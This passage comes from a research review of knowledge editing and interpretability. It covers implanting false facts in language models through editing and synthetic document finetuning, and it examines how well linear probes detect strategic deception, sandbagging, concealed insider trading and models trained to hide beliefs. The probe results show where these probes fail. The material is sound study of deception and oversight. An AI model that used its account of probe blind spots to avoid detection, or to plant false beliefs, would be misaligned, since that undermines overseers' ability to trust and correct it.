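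One cause was teacher forcing, in which the tester gives the model the correct preceding tokens before it predicts each new one. Suppose the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", with one token per name, and the edited model starts with "Marie". In ordinary use it might continue with "Curie". Under teacher forcing, the tester replaces "Marie" with "Wilhelm", which makes the other two names easy to predict, and the model scores two out of three. The usual tests also cut off the reply at the length of the right answer, which hides anything the model would have written next.

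Yang and colleagues measured these effects in Llama-3-8B using 3,000 questions. Each column of the table adds one change to those in the columns to its left. The WISE method adds a separate memory to the model.

| Method | Usual test | Instructions added | No teacher forcing | Judged by a language model | No cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 93.7 | 80.0 | 75.1 | 52.8 |
| ROME | 98.5 | 93.0 | 85.1 | 78.3 | 55.6 |
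| MEMIT | 96.5 | 90.7 | 78.6 | 70.4 | 52.9 |
| WISE | 90.8 | 83.8 | 59.2 | 48.2 | 10.8 |

Removing teacher forcing lowered ROME's score by about 8 points, and removing the cut-off lowered it by about 23. Without the cut-off, edited models often kept repeating the answer or added something irrelevant or false. One model gave the correct "April 1st" for when April Fools' Day ends at noon, but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". So some of the lost points come from models that give the right answer and then fail to stop, which is a different fault from not learning the fact.

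Newer work uses this kind of test. For example, *EtCon* (2025) evaluates complete answers, including those to questions that need several steps of reasoning.

Keeping a model up to date by editing would also require many edits. After 1,000 successive edits from QAEdit, three models edited with ROME or MEMIT each gave the new answer at most 0.2% of the time and had lost nearly all of the unrelated knowledge tested. Fine-tuned models still gave the new answer 40.5% of the time on average. In a smaller test, Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to add five batches of 20 facts. The model quickly lost facts from the first batch as later batches were added, and edits in the later batches were less successful even when first made.

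### Does the model draw the right conclusions?

If an edit makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model should also place the tower in Italy. Researchers call such changes ripple effects and often test for them with multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine the new fact with others it has already learned.

Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, generated questions of this kind automatically and found gaps of up to 24% between scores on edited facts and on related ones. This is fairly weak evidence, because they tested small GPT-2 models and ROME did badly even on the edited facts. In GPT-2 medium, its score for word overlap with the right answer was 16.4 out of 100 on edited facts and 8.7 on related ones. Some of the supposed consequences also do not follow. One rule is that spouses share a citizenship,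 so after an edit making the actress Valerie Hobson Australian, the benchmark's correct answer for her husband's citizenship is Australian too.

An edited model can also state the new answer and then deny it, for example by naming Rome and then going back to Paris. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, found that Llama-3.1-8B did this on 4.1–29.3% of direct questions, depending on the editing method. It did so more often when the prompt mentioned both the old and the new answer. Across both kinds of prompt, the rate was close to 30% for AlphaEdit and reached 47.3% for a fine-tuning method.

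Li and colleagues also forced unedited models to begin their replies with the new answer. Qwen-2.5-7B then contradicted that answer 95.6% of the time. They conclude that the flaw lies in overwriting isolated facts, whatever the method. But this model's weights were unchanged, so we would expect it to return to what it had learned. The experiment shows how a model behaves when only its words change, and the edited models contradicted themselves less often than this unedited one.

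The rate fell to 6.6% when the prompt also explained how the change came about, for instance that the tower was moved under a diplomatic agreement. Li and colleagues' method, CODE, trains the model to give the same answers without this explanation as the original model gives with it. CODE reduced self-contradiction to as little as 1.8% and raised accuracy on multi-hop questions to as much as 83.5%.

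### Measuring the depth of a belief

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these tests into a measure called belief depth. An implanted fact counts as a deep belief if the model uses it in related tasks, sticks to it when challenged, and represents it internally the same way it represents facts it learned normally.

The researchers implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and compared three methods: AlphaEdit, a system prompt written to make the fact as convincing as possible, and synthetic document finetuning. In the last method, a language model writes news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the fact as true, and the researchers train the target model on them. They used 40,000 such documents for each fact, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

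One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. To see whether the models applied it, the researchers asked them to write code to control a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models given the system prompt or trained on the documents often gave answers consistent with the false fact. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not. The edit often implanted one part of a fact without the rest.

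The researchers then challenged the models, either by telling each model that it had recently learned something false and should reason from first principles, or by having another model argue against the fact over four turns. The effect of the system prompt often disappeared, but most facts implanted through documents persisted. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, allowing up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning had a negligible effect on the implanted beliefs.

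Document training was less reliable for facts that blatantly contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text. Whether a model appears to believe a fact can therefore depend on the test.

Linear probes gave mixed evidence. A standard truth probe tended to classify the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, whether the claims came from document training or prompting. Since prompted beliefs often gave way under challenge, this result alone does not show that a belief is deep. The researchers also trained a stricter probe on a smaller model to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. It detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training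 data ended. Detection may not mean that the model disbelieved a claim, because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have picked up on those.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which is designed for short statements linking a subject to an object. Slocum and colleagues' facts came with several paragraphs of background, which the researchers had to split into single sentences. Giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each sentence did not consistently help. Its failure here is good evidence that it cannot implant a complicated story, but weaker evidence about whether it can implant simple facts, such as a person's mother tongue.

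Training on 40,000 paraphrases of the same description worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much worse for tasks that required the model to apply the fact. Direct questions therefore could not distinguish the shallow belief from the deep one. Document training also made models sometimes bring up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations. Adding web pages to the training data and starting each document with a special marker reduced this.

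### False facts in the prompt

Document training requires a new training run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would accept any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in the prompt, and then tested it on new false facts.

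A response counted as a success only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that the prompt had supplied it. On simple questions, the success rate for Qwen3-8B rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The original model often acted on a false fact too, but it almost always mentioned that the fact came from the prompt.

When a user pushed back, the new beliefs were weaker than those from separate document training. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt raised some scores, but Sutradhar and Roger caution that the model may only have learned not to mention it. So they also translated the model's intermediate activations into words. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared much more often for false facts than when the prompt contained no fact. In the trained model, they were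 about as rare for false facts as for true ones. This supports the behavioural results, although the model could represent doubt in a way that this method does not detect.

The shared model distinguished real things from invented ones better than the separately trained models did. Deeply implanting a single false belief can therefore damage a model's general ability to make this distinction.

### Methods that limit the damage

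AlphaEdit tries to protect existing knowledge by allowing only changes $\Delta$ for which

$$\Delta K_0 \approx 0,$$

where the columns of $K_0$ are keys from a sample of text, usually Wikipedia. The edited block then returns nearly the same values for those keys as before. In the earlier two-dimensional example, ROME changed the value for $(1,0)$ by $r = (-1,2)$ and also disturbed the value for $(0.6,0.8)$. The update $\Delta = r\,(1, -0.75)$, a column times a row, makes the same change for $(1,0)$. It has no effect on $(0.6,0.8)$, because $0.6 - 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0$.

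CrispEdit, which Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, introduced, protects the model's performance instead of its activations. It looks for new weights $\theta$ that produce the desired answers while satisfying

$$(\theta - \theta_0)^\top H\,(\theta - \theta_0) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\theta_0$ are the original weights and $H$ describes how sharply the model's predictions on general text get worse as the weights move in each direction. The weights can then move a long way in directions that barely affect performance. Ikram and colleagues prove that, within one layer, this approach permits every change that AlphaEdit's strict constraint permits, and usually more.

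They made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B and tested the results using Yang and colleagues' realistic method. The figures are percentages.

| Model | New answer, with instructions | New answer, without instructions | General knowledge | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.2 | 0.3 | 69.5 | 73.5 |
| MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 74.9 | 50.5 | 47.4 | 37.5 |
| CrispEdit | 79.4 | 38.4 | 69.3 | 76.5 |

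CrispEdit preserved the model's abilities far better than AlphaEdit, although AlphaEdit's edits worked more often without instructions. Part of AlphaEdit's damage may come from protecting keys sampled from Wikipedia, which contains little mathematics or code. In *Moir*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) replaced the Wikipedia sample with text the model wrote, starting from a single random token. After a batch of 20,000 AlphaEdit edits, Qwen3-8B scored 79.9% on school maths with the model-written sample, compared with 10.9% with the Wikipedia sample.

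These methods largely address the damage to other abilities, but AlphaEdit still does badly on the harder tests of the new fact. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on CounterFact, Llama gave the target in answer to 73.1% of negated prompts after AlphaEdit edits. It classified 76.5% of the new facts as true, the best result of the nine methods, but Qwen classified only 31.2% as true. Ikram and colleagues' main experiments do not cover negation or logical consequences. Neither constraint would make an edit pass such tests, because both preserve what the model could already do without requiring it to draw conclusions from the new fact.

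### What a shallow edit reveals

A shallow edit changes how the model completes certain sentences, but its judgements and inferences may still follow the old fact. If the model relied on a single record in its weights whenever it used the fact, rewriting that record should change all of those uses together. The inconsistency suggests either that these abilities draw on different parts of the network or that the edit overrides the old fact on some prompts without removing it.

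The contradictions that Li and colleagues observed do not show that the model's knowledge was shallow or incoherent before the edit. The original model may have correctly connected Darrieux's mother tongue to the rest of its knowledge about her. An edit that only makes "English" more likely would conflict with that knowledge and could produce these contradictions.

The size of a change to the weights does not determine how deeply the model holds the new belief. Slocum and colleagues repeated their document training with rank-one changes, which have the same mathematical form as a ROME update. These changes also implanted beliefs reliably, with ten passes through the documents instead of one. ROME fits its change to a few short prompts about one subject, whereas document training uses thousands of varied texts in which the fact has consequences.

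## Do the findings hold on new inputs and in other models?

The findings usually hold only in part. A probe or steering vector often works on inputs similar to those used to build it but does much worse on others, and sometimes does the opposite of what researchers intended. In several of these cases, the model contains a signal that would work on both kinds of input, but training on the original examples did not isolate it.

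### Four kinds of transfer

When researchers say that a finding generalises, they may mean that it holds under one of four changes, and holding under one is weak evidence that it holds under the others.

| What changes | Example | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| The wording | A probe trained on plain statements reads the same statements in slang | The result stays about the same |
| The kind of input | A probe trained on instructed lies reads lies that the model tells to please a user | The probe still catches most lies, at a threshold set beforehand |
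| The weights | A company fine-tunes the model or trains it again from a new random seed | The old probe, vector or circuit still works, or the same procedure finds an equivalent one |
| The model | Researchers move to a larger model or one from another company | The same procedure finds an equivalent that passes the same tests |

Just rewording the prompt changed which layer causal tracing identified for the Eiffel Tower, and edited models often fail to apply a new fact when the question changes.

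### Probes trained on instructed lies

Deception probes provide the most detailed evidence. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues paired simple factual statements with an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and trained a probe to tell from the model's activations which instruction it had received. They ignored the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not rely on whether the statement turned out to be true. The probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on more realistic deception, such as sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) and concealing insider trading.

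They also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, traced part of this result to a discrepancy in the released code, which set the threshold using scores for single tokens instead of averages over whole replies. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in a set of role-playing scenarios.

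The method did worse on a wider range of lies. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, applied it to Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets, where its average AUROC was 0.689. On one dataset, in which models under pressure contradict facts they have learned, it was 0.374, worse than guessing. Probes trained on the test datasets themselves scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations did contain information that separates lies from honest answers.

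Natarajan and colleagues then trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, tokens and layers. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC. The best single probe, which they chose using separate examples, raised the average AUROC only to 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because they used the same test results to pick the probes and to score them.

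A probe that detects one kind of lie can get another kind backwards, rating the lies as more honest than truthful answers. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested a probe on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Its AUROC was 0.84 when the model lied about itself on instruction, for example by claiming to be human, but 0.13 when the model falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous. Reversing the scores would have raised the second figure to 0.87, but nobody could have known to reverse them without labelled examples of the new lies.

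The probe also scored 0.31 on multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics, though those labels are less reliable. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the questions behind this test, and it flagged 20% as having the wrong answer marked as correct.

These probes may respond more to the instruction to lie than to the lie itself. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) studied four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In 29–41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had been told to lie but may not have lied, and it often answered correctly. In the two models where Kumar made the comparison, the probe separated these examples from honest ones about as well as it separated real lies from honest ones (an AUROC of 0.998 against 1.000 in the largest model). A probe that mainly detects the instruction may miss lies that a model tells without being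 instructed to.

### Finding a signal that transfers

A probe's failure to transfer does not show that a model represents each kind of lie separately. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model gave up its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one, including sycophantic lies, so there was a direction that worked for all of them that training on one kind of truth did not find.

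Ying and colleagues could explain almost all the differences in transfer by comparing probe directions. For directions $w_A$ and $w_B$, they calculated

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Suppose $w_A = (1,3)$ and $w_B = (1,-3)$. Their ordinary cosine similarity is $-0.8$, so they look nearly opposite. But if the first coordinate has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, the new measure is $(100-9)/(100+9) \approx 0.83$, because the coordinate on which they disagree hardly varies.

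This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The high figure is partly expected, because the measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe classifies that data almost perfectly, another with similar scores will do well too. Calculating the measure also requires a probe trained on the new kind of lie, so it is more useful for explaining a failure to transfer than for predicting one.

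Researchers can sometimes find the more general signal with little or no data from the new setting. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-playing lies in Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then trained the probe on only 14 or 15 principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most, which they chose using some labelled examples from the new datasets. The scores rose to 0.929 and 0.832.

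They also tried choosing components without new data. A language model read the training examples at the two extremes of each component and judged whether the contrast between them would apply elsewhere. A probe using the 19 highest-rated components scored 0.881 on insider trading but only 0.662 on sandbagging.

Training on more varied examples can also help. When Kumar rewrote the test texts in eight styles, such as pirate speech and academic prose, the probe on the 27-billion-parameter model did no better than chance. After training on four of the styles, the probe averaged 0.983 on the other four. The model was still lying on instruction, so this result doesn't show whether the probe would work when the model lies for other reasons.

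Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested lies that a model told without being instructed to. Llama 3.1 70B received scenarios that gave it an incentive to deceive, and another model judged whether it did. A probe trained on instructed lies had a balanced accuracy of 0.893 on these spontaneous ones, close to the 0.934 of a probe trained on spontaneous lies. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on lies and on honest replies, so guessing gives 0.5.) But 0.893 was the best result from several choices of token. Another probe, trained on instructed lies to distinguish fabrications from omissions, recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications.

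### When steering fails on new inputs

Steering can work on average but have no effect, or the opposite effect, on many inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, built vectors for 40 datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, using the contrastive method described earlier for sycophancy. Each question had two possible answers. At each of seven steering strengths, they measured the model's preference for the answer showing the target behaviour, then fitted a straight line to the results. The slope, which they call steerability, is positive if the vector works as intended and negative if it does the opposite.

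On several datasets, almost half of the inputs had a negative slope. The results also depended on irrelevant details, such as whether the target answer was option A or B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the options when building the vectors.

To test transfer, they added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and compared the old vector with one built for the new prompts:

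$$s_{\text{rel}} = \frac{s(v_A, D_B)}{s(v_B, D_B)}.$$

Here $s$ is the slope, $v_A$ and $v_B$ are vectors built from prompt sets $A$ and $B$, and $D_B$ is the test set for $B$. If $v_A$ has a slope of 1.2 on $D_B$ and $v_B$ has a slope of 1.5, relative steerability is 0.8. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts tended to work on the new ones too, though usually less well. They transferred best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both sets of prompts, which is a drawback because steering is meant to produce behaviour that a model does not normally show.

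Later work suggests how to spot an unreliable steering vector in advance. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better when the activation differences averaged into a vector point in similar directions. For example, the differences $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$ average to $(1,0)$, which represents neither well because its cosine similarity with each is only 0.45. Steering was also more reliable when the activations of positive and negative examples formed clearly separate groups.

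*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted steering failures by what the activations looked like. In the most common type, which made up 30–90% of failures depending on the model family, the prompt's activations pointed away from the steering direction. The paper takes this to mean that the model does not represent the concept for those prompts. In another 10–35% of failures, the activations looked just like those of successes, and the intended word was often the model's second to fifth most likely output. Stronger steering might work for these prompts, but checking the activations in advance would not identify them.

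Steering can transfer well. Luikham took a direction from instructed fabrications and subtracted it while the model answered the spontaneous scenarios. About 97% of the replies that had contained fabrications became honest, compared with an average of 35% for random directions, though there were few such replies. The best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe could barely detect spontaneous deception (a balanced accuracy of 0.53). A steering vector can therefore transfer well even when a probe at the same token does not.

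### Circuits and dictionaries on new inputs

A circuit can transfer in two senses. The same heads might do the same job on a new prompt format, or different heads might carry out the same algorithm. Researchers can test the first by keeping only the original heads and measuring how much of the behaviour those heads preserve on the new format. Suppose they preserve 60%, while a circuit found on the new format preserves 85% and a random set of heads of the same size preserves 20%. The model would then be reusing part of the original circuit and also relying on other components.

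An algorithm can also carry over to unfamiliar prompts. As described earlier, researchers used the indirect-object and bracket-counting circuits to predict errors on prompts unlike those they had used to find the circuits.

Function vectors test whether a few attention heads serve many tasks. Researchers use patching to find heads that matter when a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, such as giving the opposite of a word. They average those heads' outputs to get a function vector, then add it to the model's activations on a prompt without examples. If the heads carry the task, the model should perform it. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors and a related method on 11 tasks, using up to 36 models from 14 families. The results varied widely, and some models improved little or not at all. The heads could still matter in those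 models, because their average output might not be enough to start the task without the examples.

A dictionary of features can fail when familiar features appear in new combinations. Suppose a model represents "French" as $(1,0)$ and "legal" as $(0,1)$, and every French text used to train a sparse autoencoder is a legal one. Each French text then produces the activation $(1,1)$. Reconstructing it from separate unit-length features for "French" and "legal" takes a total activity of 2, while a single unit-length feature along $(1,1)$ takes only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so the sparsity penalty is lower for the combined feature. If a French recipe later produces $(1,0)$, the closest reconstruction with that feature is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which describes the recipe as half French and half legal.

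In experiments on synthetic data, sparse autoencoders have done worse on new combinations of features because the directions they learned did not match the true features. A low reconstruction error on familiar text does not rule out this problem. To detect it, researchers need texts in which the features vary separately.

### Fine-tuned models and larger models

Fine-tuning can change how a model represents different kinds of deception relative to each other. Ying and colleagues trained probes on ordinary truths in the base and chat versions of Llama, then tested them on sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.74 for the base version and 0.62 for the chat version of the 70-billion-parameter model, and 0.74 and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Each version had its own probe, so the drop did not come from reusing a base-model probe on the chat model. Post-training seems to have made the models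 represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods.

Cooney and colleagues tested probes on models trained to deceive. They surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. A model that has learned to say the sky is green may be repeating a trained response or have come to believe it. They therefore trained 13 new models whose written reasoning revealed the beliefs they were hiding. One set of models treated the user as a woman, for example by choosing feminine word endings in French translations, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

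They trained a separate version of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe for each model. Its median balanced accuracy was 0.85 when the original models lied on instruction and 0.52 on the models trained to deceive. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still ranked replies better than chance but its threshold no longer worked. The probe also did badly when a prompt told an ordinary model to hide the user's gender, which suggests the kind of lie caused much of the problem.

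A second probe read the model's activations after the model was asked whether it had just lied. Its balanced accuracy stayed at 0.85 on the prompted version of the gender task but fell to 0.65 across the trained models. The fine-tuning itself is a more likely cause of this drop.

Researchers usually can't reuse a vector in a different model and have to repeat the procedure that found it. The 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models have activation vectors of 3,840 and 5,376 numbers, so a direction from one cannot be added directly to the other. The best layer may also differ between models. Kumar estimated that deception was easiest to detect at 50%, 18%, 65% and 42% of the depth of the four models, in order of size, with very wide margins of error.

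The evidence on model size is mixed. Cooney and colleagues tested their detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and every detector worked better on instructed lies in more capable models. Kumar found that probes for larger models were more fragile when the style changed, but training on varied styles removed this pattern. The two results are compatible, since a larger model may represent the lie more clearly but also represent more incidental details that a probe can learn by mistake.

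The results of other methods depend heavily on the model. DoLa is meant to make answers more factual by favouring words whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. Da Silva and colleagues confirmed that it raised the accuracy of the first Llama 7B on TruthfulQA from 26% to 32%, but it made no difference to Llama 3 8B and lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2 72B from 44% to 39%. In the models they examined, the probabilities of right and wrong answers began to rise at the same layer, so comparing layers did little to separate them.

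Some findings hold across models. Induction heads appear in models of many sizes, and in 2023 Bricken and colleagues found similar autoencoder features in independently trained one-layer transformers. Tan and colleagues found that behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama tended to be easy to steer in Qwen too. When Natarajan and colleagues repeated their analysis on Llama 3.3 70B, the choice of instructions explained 71.0% of the variation, almost the same as in Gemma. But even small networks and dictionaries can differ between training runs on the same data.

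### What a general claim has to assume

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers often cannot say when a finding should transfer because they have not said exactly what they measured. The paper distinguishes three levels of claim, using refusal as an example. An associational claim is that activations predict whether the model refuses. An interventional claim is that changing the activations changes how often the model refuses on the tested prompts. A counterfactual claim is about a single case, such as whether a different activation would have made the model refuse a request it answered.

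Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next. Even when the evidence is at the right level, several explanations may fit it, as with the rival circuits described earlier. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, researchers cannot tell which one a feature represents, however much of that data they have. They would need examples in which one changes without the other.

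They also draw on the theory of transportability, which asks when a causal effect measured in one setting will hold in another. Suppose a vector raises refusal by 40 percentage points on direct requests and by 5 points on requests framed as role-play. If 90% of the test prompts are direct, the average effect is 36.5 points. If only 20% of real requests are direct, we should expect

$$\sum_z p_{\text{new}}(z)\,\text{effect}(z) = 0.2 \times 40 + 0.8 \times 5 = 12 \text{ points}.$$

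This calculation assumes that the effect on each kind of request stays the same and that the tests covered every kind. If users also write in untested languages, the average doesn't measure the effect on those requests.

Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They classified claims by words such as "encodes", which some authors use loosely, so their estimate measures how claims are worded, not how many findings are wrong.

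Their view that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable seems too strong for simple interventions, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and see what the model does. It is harder to know which change corresponds to a concept such as "the same request, but recognised as harmful".

Some researchers prefer to judge methods by their success on useful tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task supports a wider claim only if the test rules out explanations that would fail elsewhere. This demand is reasonable, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that their framework can predict failures.

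### Tests to run before claiming generality

A study that claims a general result should do at least the following:

- Say which of the four changes the claim covers, and what result would count against it.
- Choose the layer, threshold and steering strength before looking at the new data.
- Hold out whole kinds of input, as well as individual examples. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) does this by training a probe on instructed lies and testing it on up to three other kinds.
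- Report results for each dataset, along with the share of inputs on which an intervention has the opposite effect.
- Compare the old probe, vector or circuit with one built on the new data and with a random one. If the new one works and the old one does not, the information is there but the original method missed it.
- Vary features that usually occur together, such as the topic of a text and its language.
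- Repeat the procedure with another random seed, a fine-tuned version and a model from another family.
- Repeat the intervention in the new setting if the claim is about causes.

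## Do these methods beat simpler ones?

These methods usually don't beat simpler ones on the tasks that researchers have compared most carefully. Prompting steers models better than adding vectors does, and linear probes detect known concepts better than sparse autoencoders do. Agents searching for hidden behaviour have done best with tools that never read a model's activations. The case for internal methods is stronger when a model's own explanations are missing or false, or when nobody knows what to look for.

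A baseline is the simpler method that a new method is compared against. Suppose a steering vector raises the share of a chatbot's replies that are in French from 2% to 70%. This is a correct finding about the model's internals, but if the instruction "Answer in French" raises the share to 99%, nobody needs the vector to get French replies. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that researchers should judge interpretability by what it lets people do, and they list prompting and fine-tuning as the baselines to beat. They still see value in exploratory work that has no application yet.

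### Steering against prompting

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison, tested ways to make four models bring up topics such as coffee or chess in reply to open-ended prompts. Methods that translate activations into words from the model's vocabulary worked better than sparse autoencoders or probes. But the interventions often made the text less coherent, and prompting did better.

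Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, ran a much larger test on two Gemma 2 models. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the published labels of sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples, which the other methods could learn from. The steered model then had to follow ordinary instructions while working the concept into its reply. Another language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$), and the overall score was

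$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}.$$

A fluent, relevant reply scores $3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5$ if it includes the concept only partly, and 0 if it leaves the concept out.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method could detect the concepts in text. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, a trained intervention on activations | 0.741 | – |
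| LoRA, fine-tuning with small added matrices | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with the training examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | – | 0.914 |

Prompting had a built-in advantage, since developers train these models to follow instructions. Its lead also grew with model size, as its score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one while ReFT-r1's fell slightly. LoReFT, which also works on activations, came second, so simple vectors may do badly because of how researchers choose them rather than because activations are a poor place to intervene.

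Much of the autoencoders' poor detection score came from choosing features by their published labels. Choosing a feature with the training examples instead raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so the detection test was also fairly easy.

Autoencoders steered better in two later studies. Arad and colleagues raised their steering scores by discarding features that had little effect on the output, as described earlier. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled the features using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched each feature to the tag whose posts activated it most reliably. When they steered with the 50 best matches, the scores for several sites came close to LoRA's score in the original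 benchmark but stayed below prompting's.

This is only a partial reversal. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the topics that the autoencoder captured best, while Wu and colleagues sampled theirs. Jørgensen and Hansen also reused LoRA's old score instead of testing LoRA on the new topics, where it might have done better, as prompting did. They describe feature steering as a controlled way of damaging a model, and consider it more useful for checking what a feature means than for finished products.

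### Dictionaries against linear probes

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported trying to detect harmful requests with sparse autoencoders. They trained probes on harmful and harmless prompts, some of which included jailbreaks (text designed to get round a model's safety training), and tested them on other datasets with new jailbreaks. They expected a probe that used only a few interpretable features to ignore incidental details and so transfer better than one that used the whole activation.

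An ordinary linear probe did best on the new data, with an AUROC of 0.999. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature did much worse and could not even fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features fitted the training data but did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The autoencoder had lost relevant information, which was part of the problem. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, the probe's AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on new ones. The team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders, citing other negative results as well as its own.

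*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from spotting front-page headlines to judging grammar. The researchers tested whether autoencoder probes would help someone who already had five standard kinds of classifier. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data, once with the autoencoder probes among the options and once without, and compared the two choices on separate test data.

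With plenty of data, the autoencoder probe scored best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including it among the options slightly lowered the average test score. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one class rare, or giving some examples the wrong label. Autoencoders did not help on average in any of these conditions.

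They also did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French, because it responded to the English words rather than their meaning.

Autoencoders can look better when the baseline is weak. The first probes read only the last token of each text, and autoencoder probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When the autoencoder probes could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, they won on 19.6%, but the baseline still read only the last token. When the baseline could also use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%. In a forum post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels recall that early gains disappeared whenever they worked hard on the baseline.

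These results count against dictionaries of features but in favour of probes, which also read activations. It is less clear that probes detect concepts better than a language model that reads the text, since in Wu and colleagues' test the best probes scored 0.94 and a prompted language model scored 0.93. A probe's main advantage may be that it needs little extra computation, because it reuses activations the model has already computed.

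### Finding hidden behaviour

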